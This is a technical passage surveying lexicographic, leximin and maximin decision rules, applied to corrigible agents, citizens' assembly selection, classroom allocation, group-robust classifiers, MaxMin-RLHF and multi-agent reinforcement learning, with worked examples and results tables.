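Slack also reverses the priority within the tolerated range. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who accepts a journey up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest. If the fastest route takes 60 minutes, the traveller will accept 72 for the slightest gain on the second objective, but no gain, however large, would justify a 73rd minute. Slack therefore caps the total loss on the first objective, at least when it applies to the whole journey and not to each turn. It doesn't set a finite exchange rate between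 the objectives.

Slack causes menu dependence because it is measured from the best available option. Suppose A scores 0.95 for safety and 10 for output, B scores 0.97 and 5, and the slack is 0.03. The agent chooses A. If an option C scoring 0.99 and 1 becomes available, A falls outside the permitted range, and the agent switches to B. With a fixed safety threshold of 0.94, it would choose A both times.

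A second family of algorithms in Skalse and colleagues' paper adjusts the agent's policy directly. At each step, the agent improves a weighted sum of its objectives, but the weight on safety rises whenever safety falls more than τ below the level already achieved. Because the weights change to enforce this limit, they don't set a fixed rate for trading safety against other objectives.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with other methods for learning under safety constraints. In one test, the agent had to cross a grid while avoiding unsafe squares, and at each step it had a 10 per cent chance of moving in a random direction. The safest algorithm, which was lexicographic, earned no reward. Two other lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as most of the alternatives and earned the most reward. In another test, which simulated a busy road junction, every method caused about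 as many collisions as a driver acting at random, but learned to earn more reward for reaching the destination. They say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" when the first objective is too difficult. For a real car, it would be better to stop, which would require a fixed threshold and a rule for what to do when no option meets it.

Fixed thresholds are harder to learn, however. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reports that versions of Q-learning with thresholds perform very poorly in most cases. They do so because the agent must remember how much of the first objective it has already secured, a problem maximin agents also face.

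### Nayebi's five safety objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies lexical ordering to *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The agent's five objectives, in order of priority, are deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

Nayebi criticizes training methods that merge all norms into a single learned score, but his agent also maximizes a single number, a weighted sum of the five objectives. The sum gives the same verdicts as a lexical ordering only if the gaps between the weights are large enough. For instance, if task value lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest penalty for irreversible effects that the agent must never accept for the sake of its task, the fourth and fifth weights must satisfy

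α₄ > (2B/c) α₅.

If B is 1 and c is one ten-millionth, avoiding irreversible effects must have more than 20 million times the weight of the task. The task can still outweigh penalties smaller than c. This prevents minute differences from deciding everything, but only by letting them be traded against the task at a finite rate.

The first theorem covers a single decision, in which the agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself off. With suitable weights, the best policy always waits, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and, within those limits, does the task as well as it can. If the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the error.

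For longer tasks, Nayebi assumes that three safety margins, which measure what the agent loses by acting without approval, lying or causing irreversible effects, all exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ). Here W is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by B. This assumption is very restrictive. If the smallest margin is m, Nayebi's definitions imply that the second, third and fourth weights each exceed m and the first exceeds 2m, so W is more than 5m. The assumption can therefore hold only if 10γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/11. Such an agent gives a reward two steps away less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1, but that also increases W, so the limit on γ remains.

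The bound on the probability of a violation also grows more than elevenfold with each extra step, so even small learning errors soon make it uninformative. The theorem assumes that any new agents the system creates inherit its objectives. Nayebi proves that if an attacker could have rewritten them, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

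## Leximin algorithms for fair division and citizens' assemblies

Organisers in several countries use leximin to select citizens' assemblies, groups of randomly chosen people who meet to make recommendations on a public question. Their software solves a series of ordinary optimization problems because leximin has no single score to maximize.

### Raising the lowest level, then the next

The standard method maximizes the lowest welfare level, fixes the welfare of the people who can't rise above it, and repeats this for everyone else. Suppose a physiotherapist has 12 hours to divide among Ana, Ben and Cleo, who all start with a welfare of 0. Each hour raises Ana's welfare by 1, Ben's by 2 and Cleo's by 3, but Ana can benefit from at most 2 hours and Ben from at most 3.

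1. Maximize the lowest level. Ana can't rise above 2, and there is enough time to bring the other two to 2 as well, so the answer is 2.
2. Find out who is stuck there. The program tries to raise each person above 2 while keeping the others at 2 or more. It fails only for Ana, so it fixes her at 2.
3. Maximize the lower of Ben's and Cleo's levels. Ben can't rise above 6, so the program fixes him at 6.
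4. Give Cleo the remaining 7 hours, which bring her to 21.

The leximin solution is (2, 6, 21). The second step is necessary because the solver may stop at (2, 2, 2), which doesn't show who must stay at 2.

At least one person is always stuck at the highest minimum if the agent can average its plans. Suppose that for each of the three people, some plan raised that person above 2 and left nobody below 2. The average of those three plans would put everyone above 2, so 2 wouldn't have been the highest minimum. Without averaging, the method can fail. If the only options are (1, 3) and (3, 1), the highest minimum is 1, but each person gets more than 1 in one of the options, so the program finds nobody to fix at 1.

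Standard solvers can't maximize the sorted levels directly, because the person in second-lowest place changes from plan to plan, so the second-lowest level is not a simple function of the hours each person gets. The operations researchers Ogryczak and Śliwiński avoid this problem by maximizing the lowest level, then the sum of the two lowest, then the sum of the three lowest, and so on. This gives the same ranking as leximin, because once the lowest level is at its maximum, the sum of the two lowest can rise only if the second-lowest does.

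The sum of the t lowest levels is the smallest total that any group of t people has. Writing a constraint for every such group is hopeless, since 100 people form about 10²⁹ groups of 50. Ogryczak and Śliwiński use an equivalent formula,

maxᵣ [ t·r − Σⱼ max(0, r − uⱼ) ],

where uⱼ is person j's level and r can be any number. For the two lowest entries of (2, 6, 21), r = 6 gives 12 − 4 = 8, which is 2 + 6, and no other r gives more. Each sum needs only one extra variable per person, plus r. Although the method adds people's levels together, it doesn't bring aggregation back, because each sum matters only between options that tie on all the earlier ones.

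Indivisible goods remain hard to allocate by leximin, however the problem is formulated. Suppose an agent must divide items between two people who agree on what each item is worth, and each person's welfare is the total value of her items. If the items are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the highest possible minimum is 15, reached by giving one person the 8 and the 7 and the other person the rest. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split evenly like this is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Maximizing the minimum is at least as hard, because the result would show whether an even split exists. Maximizing the sum is easy when values add up in this way, because the agent can give each item to whoever values it most.

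### Volunteers, quotas and lotteries over panels

Places on a citizens' assembly are also indivisible, but organisers can divide the chance of getting one. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) applies leximin to these chances.

Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom 2 to 5 per cent typically respond. The volunteers are unrepresentative, often with too many university graduates, so organisers set quotas. A 40-person panel might need 19 to 21 women. To meet the quotas, organisers must give volunteers from underrepresented groups a better chance of selection.

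Earlier programs built the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. They usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled how likely each volunteer was to be on it. Flanigan and colleagues instead compute a lottery over whole panels. If the lottery selects panel P with probability λ(P), volunteer i's chance is

πᵢ = the sum of λ(P) over all panels P that include i.

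Their program, also called Leximin, makes the lowest πᵢ as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This applies leximin to people's prospects. Applying it to outcomes would be useless here, because every valid panel gives the same number of people a place.

### Column generation

There are far too many valid panels to list, but a theorem of Carathéodory implies that some optimal lottery uses no more panels than there are volunteers. Column generation, a standard technique for very large optimization problems, searches for those panels and can be used to maximize the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers.

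1. Start with a few valid panels.
2. Find the lottery over these panels that makes the lowest chance as high as possible.
3. Give the volunteers who hold that lottery back positive weights that add up to 1, and everyone else a weight of 0. The solver produces these weights as a by-product of the second step.
4. Search all valid panels for the one whose members have the greatest total weight.
5. If that total is higher than the current lowest chance, add the panel and return to the second step. Otherwise, stop.

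Suppose a panel must consist of one woman and one man, and the volunteers are Ana, Ben, Carl and Dan. The program starts with the panel of Ana and Ben. Carl and Dan have no chance of selection, so they get all the weight, and the program adds the panel of Ana and Carl. Dan still has no chance, so he gets all the weight, and the program adds the panel of Ana and Dan. The best lottery now picks each panel with probability one third. Each man has a weight of one third and Ana has none, so every valid panel has a total weight of one third. This equals the lowest chance of selection, so the program stops.

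This stopping rule guarantees the best possible minimum. Under any lottery, the lowest chance of selection can't exceed the weighted average of everyone's chances, and that average can't exceed the total weight of the heaviest panel. The program then fixes the chances that can't rise any further and repeats the search for the remaining people.

Finding even one valid panel is NP-hard in general, so the fourth step could in theory take impractically long. Flanigan and colleagues use integer programming, which searches for whole-number solutions, and report that the procedure ends after few rounds in practice.

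### Results from ten assemblies

Flanigan and colleagues compared Leximin with Legacy, the program the UK's Sortition Foundation had used before, on data from ten assemblies run by six organisations. In the table, the equal chance is the chance each volunteer would have without quotas. The Legacy figures are upper bounds with 99 per cent confidence, and the running times are from a 2017 laptop.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Panel | Equal chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, Leximin | Leximin running time |
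|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | 0.32% | 6.7% | 20 seconds |
| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 0.17% | 4.0% | 9 seconds |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% | 6 seconds |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | 0.11% | 4.7% | 46 seconds |
| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% | 67 minutes |
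| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% | 7 minutes |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% | 37 seconds |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% | 1 second |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% | 1 minute |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% | 3 minutes |

Leximin improved the chances of many volunteers. Across the ten assemblies, Legacy gave between 13 and 56 per cent of volunteers a lower chance of selection than Leximin gave anyone. The people Legacy almost never selected tended to have many overrepresented characteristics.

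Even if such people volunteer more often, this usually cannot make up for their lower chance of selection. The equal chance was typically more than 100 times Legacy's lowest, but when 2 to 5 per cent of people respond on average, nobody can be 100 times as likely as average to respond.

By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used Leximin to select more than 40 panels. Organisations in Belgium, Denmark, Germany and the United States had also adopted it, and anyone can run it on Panelot, a free website.

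### A lottery that people can watch

Volunteers have little reason to trust a lottery run inside a computer. In 2020, organisers in Michigan converted their lottery into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits from lottery machines. Volunteers could see how many of the panels included them, and so know their chances of being chosen.

Rounding the lottery this way changes people's chances slightly. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia proved in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* that a list of m panels with k members each can keep everyone's chance within k/m of its original value. For 35 members and 1,000 panels, that permits a change of 3.5 percentage points, which is more than half of the lowest chance in the table's first row. The actual losses in 11 real assemblies were much smaller, with the best rounding method lowering the minimum chance by at most 0.21 percentage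 points.

### Misreporting and the Goldilocks objective

Organisers usually rely on volunteers to describe themselves. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy, with two seats for people less concerned about climate change and eight for people more concerned. Of 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer has an 8 in 96 chance of being selected, or about 8 per cent, but can raise it to 2 in 5, or 40 per cent, by claiming to be less concerned.

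Any method that meets the quotas and treats members of a group alike creates this incentive to misreport, but leximin can make it much stronger. Suppose half of a panel must live in the city and half in the countryside, and half must own their homes and half rent. These quotas require equal numbers of city owners and country renters. If most volunteers are city owners and none are country renters, no city owner can serve. If one city owner then claims to be a country renter, the organisers can select one other city owner whenever they select him. Selecting him is the only way to raise the other city owners' chances above zero, so leximin puts him on every panel, and his own chance rises from 0 to 100 per cent.

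Flanigan and colleagues tested this on eight real data sets, enlarging each pool by copying it. Under leximin, the gain from lying stayed high even in large pools. Claiming the most underrepresented answer to every question worked well, so volunteers could lie effectively without access to the program. Minimizing the highest chance of selection instead made the gain from lying much smaller as the pool grew, but it left at least one volunteer in every data set with no chance of selection.

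Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimizes

(highest chance / average chance) + γ (average chance / lowest chance),

where γ sets the importance of the lowest chance. Suppose the average is 10 per cent and γ is 1. A lottery with chances from 5 to 100 per cent scores 10 + 2 = 12, and one with chances from 4 to 40 per cent scores 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. Leximin selects the first and Goldilocks the second. Goldilocks thus gives up absolute priority for the person with the lowest chance. But it looks only at the two extremes, so it doesn't let small gains add up across many people.

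Baharav and Flanigan found that in most of their real data sets, Goldilocks made the lowest chance nearly as high as possible while keeping the highest chance nearly as low as possible. Its results were less impressive in a later comparison on 47 assemblies, where the average highest chance was 95.8 per cent, only slightly below the 97.5 per cent under leximin, and the average lowest chance was 7.7 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent under leximin. Sometimes the quotas force one volunteer onto every panel, which fixes the highest chance at 100 per cent. The formula then does not reward keeping other people's chances down.

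### Choosing uniformly among valid panels

*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) makes that comparison and raises another objection. Suppose organisers must select two of four volunteers, with no quotas. They could toss a coin to choose either Ana and Ben or Carl and Dan, or they could pick at random from all six possible pairs. Everyone has a 50 per cent chance either way, so leximin ranks the two methods equally. But with the coin toss, Ana can serve only with Ben. Column generation tends to produce lotteries like the coin toss because it uses few panels.

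De Azevedo and Gölz instead give every valid panel the same probability, which makes the lottery as random as the quotas allow. This is easy to explain, since it amounts to drawing random panels until one meets the quotas. It also leaves organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas. Their program produced a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies. However, the lowest chance of selection averaged 3.4 per cent, less than half of leximin's.

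They also removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and checked whether the panels would still meet them by chance. In many cases, the lottery from column generation had zero probability of doing so. Its panels also contained fewer distinct combinations of characteristics, scoring 0.82 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.91 for the uniform lottery.

Column generation, rather than leximin, seems to cause this lack of variety. When de Azevedo and Gölz targeted leximin's selection probabilities and made the lottery as random as possible around them, the score rose to 0.91. But this combination is slower. It worked for only 48 of the assemblies, and in some larger ones the program completed only a couple of steps towards leximin's probabilities in the time available. De Azevedo and Gölz are adding the uniform lottery to Panelot as an option, and may add the combined version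 later.

### Unused classrooms

California's Proposition 39 requires public schools to share unused classrooms fairly with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Shah explains in lecture slides that each charter school needs a certain number of classrooms and finds only some sites acceptable. Its welfare is the probability that it gets all the classrooms it needs at one acceptable site.

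In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah worked with a major California school district and proved that a leximin lottery over possible allocations has four properties.

- **Proportionality:** with n schools, each has at least a 1/n chance of a place, if any acceptable site is large enough for it. The organisers could guarantee this much by picking one school at random, and leximin can't make the lowest chance any worse.
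- **Envy-freeness:** no school would prefer another school's prospects to its own.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other lottery is better for one school and at least as good for all the others.
- **Group strategyproofness:** no group of schools can all gain by lying about their needs.

Volunteers for a citizens' assembly can gain by lying because quotas can make one volunteer's chance of selection depend on another being selected. Charter schools only compete for space, so no school's place depends on another school getting one.

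Leximin can still leave classrooms empty. Suppose two schools want a site with six classrooms, and one school needs all six while the other needs only one. Leximin gives each school an even chance of getting the site, so they fill 3.5 classrooms on average. Kurokawa and colleagues proved that the average is always at least a quarter of the largest number the schools could fill.

### Why leximin works in these cases

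An assembly's organisers close the pool of volunteers before the program runs, so the program can't raise the lowest chance of selection by removing someone from the pool. A hospital system, by contrast, could improve the condition of its worst-off patient by discharging the sickest one. But leximin doesn't help people who were never invited to volunteer. In Germany, municipalities hold residents' contact details, and organisers can approach only a limited number of municipalities. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, by Gölz, Maly and colleagues, therefore presents separate algorithms for choosing the cities while giving all residents an equal chance of being invited.

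Leximin is also unusually well suited to distributing chances of selection, which lie between 0 and 1 and are on the same scale for everyone. Some volunteers may want a place more than others, but organisers who aim at equal access can ignore this. The chances add up to the number of places, so a rule that maximized their sum would rank all valid lotteries equally. If leximin raises one person's chance by a percentage point, the other people's chances fall by exactly one point in total. This rules out the resource sinks that Arrow and Harsanyi feared. Classrooms have no such fixed total, but the guarantee of a quarter limits the waste.

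Because the program designs the lottery, it can compute everyone's chance of selection exactly, so measurement error can't be mistaken for hardship. The achievable chances form a convex polytope, and Abernethy and colleagues showed that for such sets, small numerical errors can't push the answer far from the leximin optimum. However, the program can't check the information that volunteers give about themselves, so they can exploit it by misreporting.

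Finally, organisers draw the lottery once, so the program doesn't have to keep a record of whom it has helped. This advantage disappears if panelists drop out. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* that existing selection methods don't address how to choose replacements. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, try to choose a panel that will still be representative after people leave, which means giving up some equality in people's chances of selection.

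## Maximin objectives in machine learning

The search for citizens' panels repeatedly put weight on the volunteers with the lowest chance of selection, then looked for the panel with the greatest total weight. Machine-learning researchers train maximin systems in much the same way, but they replace the search over panels with ordinary training and usually weight groups of people instead of individuals.

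### Weights against a learner

The lowest number in a list is also the lowest weighted average that the list can produce, because the average is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest entry. If Jₖ(π) is what person or group k can expect under policy π, a maximin agent therefore looks for

max over π of min over w of [w₁J₁(π) + … + w_K J_K(π)],

where the weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1. This describes a game between two players. A *learner* chooses the policy and tries to raise the weighted sum, while a *regulator* chooses the weights and tries to lower it. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, use these names. The learner needs only a standard algorithm for a single reward, because the weights stay fixed while it trains. The regulator then shifts weight towards whoever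 is doing worst.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent that repeatedly chooses among three actions, which give two recipients, here called Ana and Ben, (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). Suppose their weights start at 0.6 and 0.4, and after each round a regulator doubles the weight of whoever got less and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

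| Round | Weights | Weighted scores of the three actions | Learner picks | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1.8, 1.2, 1.0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | 0.43, 0.57 | 1.3, 1.7, 1.0 | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1.8, 1.2, 1.0 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |

Over many rounds, the average approaches (1.5, 1.5), whose minimum is the highest that any mixture of the actions can achieve. Versions of this procedure can also approach leximin.

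The solution is the mixture of policies from all the rounds. The policy from round 3 alone would give Ben nothing. Nor can an engineer recover the solution from the best weights, which are 0.5 each. At those weights the first two actions tie, so an agent trained on the weighted sum might favour Ana every time. Park and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably. With a bonus of size α, it takes each of the first two actions with probability

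1 / (2 + e^(−1/(2α))),

which is 49.8 per cent when α is 0.1.

The learner never picks (1, 1), because one of the other two actions scores at least 1.5 whatever the weights are. Like the coin tosses discussed earlier, this mixture suits people who benefit from the agent's decisions repeatedly, but not patients who each need a single treatment. Eaton and colleagues warn that any one policy in their mixture may badly violate the requirements that the mixture meets on average. They address this by penalizing each policy's shortfalls without letting another policy's surplus cancel them.

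In every round, then, the learner maximizes a weighted sum that trades Ana's gains and losses against Ben's at a finite rate. The regulator changes that rate in response, and only this stops small gains to one from continuing to outweigh a large loss to the other. If an engineer freezes the weights on Ana and Ben after training and lets the agent keep learning, the agent simply maximizes a fixed weighted sum.

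### Classifiers

In 2020 Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues applied this game to neural networks as *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO. One of their data sets consisted of bird photographs that usually showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. A classifier trained to minimize average error relied on the background, so it often misclassified waterbirds on land, which appeared in only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs. Group DRO treats each combination of bird and background as a group and raises a group's weight when the classifier does badly on it.

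Work on *minimax group fairness*, which Eaton and colleagues trace to papers from 2020 and 2021, applies the maximin objective to demographic groups. It is an alternative to fairness rules that require equal error rates. If a rule that equalizes outcomes leaves every group at 5, the worst-off group under maximin gets at least 5, because maximin makes the lowest outcome as high as possible. Every group therefore does at least as well under maximin as under any equalizing rule.

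### Language models and people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. If 80 per cent of people prefer response x and 20 per cent prefer y, the best-fitting model predicts that x wins 80 per cent of the time, and a language model trained on it will favour x. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the resulting loss to a group has a lower bound, which rises as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. They propose an alternative to fitting a single reward model.

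1. Sort the annotators into a fixed number of clusters and fit a reward model to each cluster. Move each annotator to the cluster whose model best predicts her choices, refit the models, and repeat until the clusters settle.
2. Find the cluster with the lowest average reward under the current language model.
3. Train the language model to raise that cluster's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Return to step 2.

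The regulator here puts all its weight on one cluster at a time. *MPO* (2025) likewise derives MaxMin-RLHF from the weighted-sum approach by minimizing over the weights, and argues that both have notable practical limitations.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, using film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. With one reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long, while with MaxMin-RLHF it wrote reviews that were positive and short. But the groups barely disagreed, since each was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted, and a review can easily be positive and short, so satisfying one group didn't require sacrificing the other.

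A larger test used the model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of simulated groups. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the newly trained model over the original. The first figure in each cell is for the group that was in the majority when the data were uneven.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
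| One reward model, groups equal in size | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| One reward model, majority ten times as large | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF did much better for the minority than a single reward model trained on unbalanced data, but its own reward models learned from evenly divided groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row, its advantage is eight points for one group and about three or less for the others. With only 50 test prompts, a difference of two points is about one prompt. GPT-4 supplied the annotations by following a written description of each group's preferences, so the groups contained little of the disagreement found among real people.

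The more recent *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares each group with its own benchmark instead of looking for the worst-off group. The benchmark is the highest average welfare the system could have achieved for the group by giving all its members the same random mix of responses. A group's *distortion* is this benchmark divided by its actual average welfare, so a distortion of 1.25 means that the benchmark is 25 per cent higher. The paper's algorithm learns from one comparison per user and can respond differently to members of different groups, which may overlap.

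They prove that, as the data grow, every group's distortion falls to at most

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

where β measures how reliably people choose the response they like more. The limit is 1.3 when β is 2 and 5 when β is 10. It rises because people who always choose their favourite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it. No algorithm can guarantee a lower limit in the worst case, although groups whose members agree can do much better.

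In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same lottery over responses. Brodkey and colleagues present their guarantee as stronger than a minimax one because it covers every group. The guarantee is easier to achieve when people can receive different things. If half the users value only one response and the other half only another, a shared lottery gives them an average of half their maximum welfare, while a system that can tell them apart satisfies everyone. An agent that must choose a single route for a road can't avoid the conflict this way.

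### Agents that act over time

Park and colleagues tested their max-min algorithm against one that maximized the average of the objectives and another that maximized the expected value of the lowest total. In the first test, an agent had limited time to collect one item of one type and three of another from a maze.

| Method | First type (at most 1) | Second type (at most 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' algorithm | 0.96 | 2.88 |
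| Average of the objectives | 0.76 | 2.56 |
| Expected value of the lowest total | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The max-min agent collected more of both types, so it also had a higher average than the averaging agent. The averaging agent therefore hadn't learned its task well, since an agent can collect all four items. The test measures how well the algorithms learned more than what an agent loses by following maximin. The third agent did badly because its estimates all started at zero, and the lower of the two totals stays at zero until the agent has found both types, which it rarely did early in training.

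In their other test, Park and colleagues simulated a junction with heavier traffic from the north and south. The algorithm learned weights of 0.43 and 0.30 for those directions and 0.15 and 0.12 for the east and west. It achieved the best result for the worst-served direction, and its standard deviation across directions was 175, compared with 937 for the averaging agent. Most of this advantage disappeared when they held the weights constant. They measured success by the lowest *expected* total, which reflects prospects rather than outcomes, so the comparison favours their method over the agent that maximized the expected lowest total.

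Matsui's agents follow leximin and treat each individual as a separate objective. In Matsui, *A Study of Joint Policies Considering Bottlenecks and Fairness* (2019), four hunters chase a target on a grid whose edges wrap around. Because fewer moves are better, leximin first minimizes the largest number of moves made by any hunter, then the second largest, and so on. The table gives the busiest hunter's moves followed by the average, for a target that moves predictably and for one that sometimes moves at random.

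| Objective | 5×5 grid, predictable | 7×7 grid, predictable | 5×5 grid, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total moves | 3.50, 1.79 | 6.15, 3.00 | 5.58, 3.10 |
| Busiest hunter only | 2.90, 2.39 | 4.27, 4.08 | 4.98, 3.90 |
| Busiest hunter, then total | 2.67, 1.88 | 4.02, 3.46 | 4.77, 3.75 |
| Leximin | 2.62, 1.94 | 4.02, 3.51 | 4.93, 3.89 |

When the agents minimized total moves, many hunters never moved and a few made most of the moves. On the small predictable grid, leximin cut the busiest hunter's moves by a quarter and raised the average by 8 per cent. When the target moved at random, leximin cut the busiest hunter's moves by only 12 per cent and raised the average by 25 per cent, and breaking ties by total moves did slightly better on both measures. In the table, minimizing only the busiest hunter's moves does worse than leximin on that measure, which couldn't happen if the method were exact.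 Matsui acknowledges that the learning rule is a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the best joint policy, partly because the right action depends on what each hunter has already done.

In *A Study Toward Multi-Objective Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Considering Worst Case and Fairness Among Agents* (2023), Matsui gave each hunter its own learning table. When the hunters could practise systematically on every situation, leximin reduced the busiest hunter's moves from 16.7 to 7.1 on a 5×5 grid with a randomly moving target. When they had to learn while hunting on a 7×7 grid, the busiest hunter made 70.3 moves under the total objective and 66.6 under leximin. This difference may be noise, since the leximin figure varied between 61 and 76 over the last few hundred hunts.

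In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) apply maximin to agents that pursue only their own rewards. A mediator decides which agent moves first in each round and tries to maximize the lowest total reward. In their example, two players must choose between a film and a ballet, and whoever leads gets 2 while the other gets 1. Over ten rounds, the totals are 20 and 10 if the same player always leads, but 15 each if the mediator alternates the leader. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi report fairer results than their baselines in several simulated environments.

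### Small, mislabelled and hopeless groups

A large neural network can memorize every photograph in its training set. Its training error is then zero for every group, even if it still misclassifies most new photographs of waterbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the training loss of the worst-performing group, so it has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO was not enough on its own for this reason. Combining it with a heavier penalty on complex solutions or with early stopping raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks and kept average accuracy high.

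Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues showed in 2022 that engineers could often match such results without solving a maximin game, by balancing the groups in the training data. They found that information about groups mattered most for choosing among trained models. Balancing sets the weights in advance, so a large enough gain for one group can still outweigh a loss to another. Its success shows that a better weighted sum is enough on those benchmarks, where the main problem is that some groups are rare.

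Small groups also have the noisiest scores, so the regulator may pick one by chance, which is an example of the bias in noisy minima. Wrong labels cause a more persistent error. If 30 per cent of one group's labels are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier will have a measured error of 30 per cent on that group. Suppose classifier A has measured errors of 31 per cent on this group and 5 per cent on everyone else, while classifier B has 30 and 29 per cent. Maximin selects B, which lowers the mislabelled group's measured error by one percentage point and raises everyone else's by 24. The mislabelled group will still look worst after any amount of training, so maximin will keep giving it weight. It is a resource sink like the ones Arrow and Harsanyi described, except that its members may not be badly off.

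One remedy is to subtract from each group's error the error it would have under the best classifier for that group. If that is 30 per cent for the mislabelled group and 4 per cent for the others, A's excess error is 1 point for every group, while B's is 0 for the mislabelled group and 25 points for the others, so the agent selects A. Brodkey and colleagues use a ratio to the same effect. But this approach also excuses poor results for people who are hard to serve for a real reason, such as speech recognizer users with severe speech impairments. Scoring people's welfare as a share of the most they could reach has the same problem.

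Another remedy is to maximize total reward on condition that every group gets at least a fixed amount, rather than maximizing the lowest group's reward. Eaton and colleagues tested this on a simulated network in which an agent moves between nodes or stays put. Nodes are grouped into three classes by their number of connections, and each step at a node earns its group 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. An agent that only maximizes the total moves to a well-connected node and stays there, earning close to 0.3 per step. With a minimum of 0.04 per group, the agent met the requirement after a few rounds of training.

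Ignoring the time spent moving, we estimate that the agent must spend 40 per cent of its steps in the poorest group and 20 per cent in the middle one to meet the floor of 0.04, which lowers the total to 0.20. Raising the floor to its maximum, about 0.055, would make all three groups equal but lower the total to 0.16. A designer who stops at 0.04 avoids this further drop, but has to decide how much is enough. The experiment compares the method only with the unconstrained optimum, and the algorithm it uses is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

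### Who belongs to which group

Suppose an agent must choose between two plans for four patients, and it selects the plan with the higher lowest group average. Plan P leaves the patients at (1, 9, 5, 5) and plan Q at (4, 4, 4, 4). If the agent groups the first patient with the second and the third with the fourth, both groups average 5 under P and 4 under Q, so it selects P. If it groups the first with the third and the second with the fourth, the groups average 3 and 7 under P and still 4 under Q, so it selects Q. Maximin over individuals would select Q under any grouping.

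Groups defined by one characteristic at a time can hide people in the same way. If young men and old women have a reward of 10, young women and old men have 0, and all four groups are the same size, then men, women, the young and the old each average 5. Eaton and colleagues therefore include every intersection. With d yes-or-no characteristics there can be 2ᵈ intersections, or about a million for 20 characteristics. Their regulator uses an optimization program to search for the group with the lowest reward, instead of checking each group in turn. For groups defined by combinations of characteristics, they prove that the number of rounds grows only moderately with d. Their experiment didn't test this part of the method because its groups didn't overlap.

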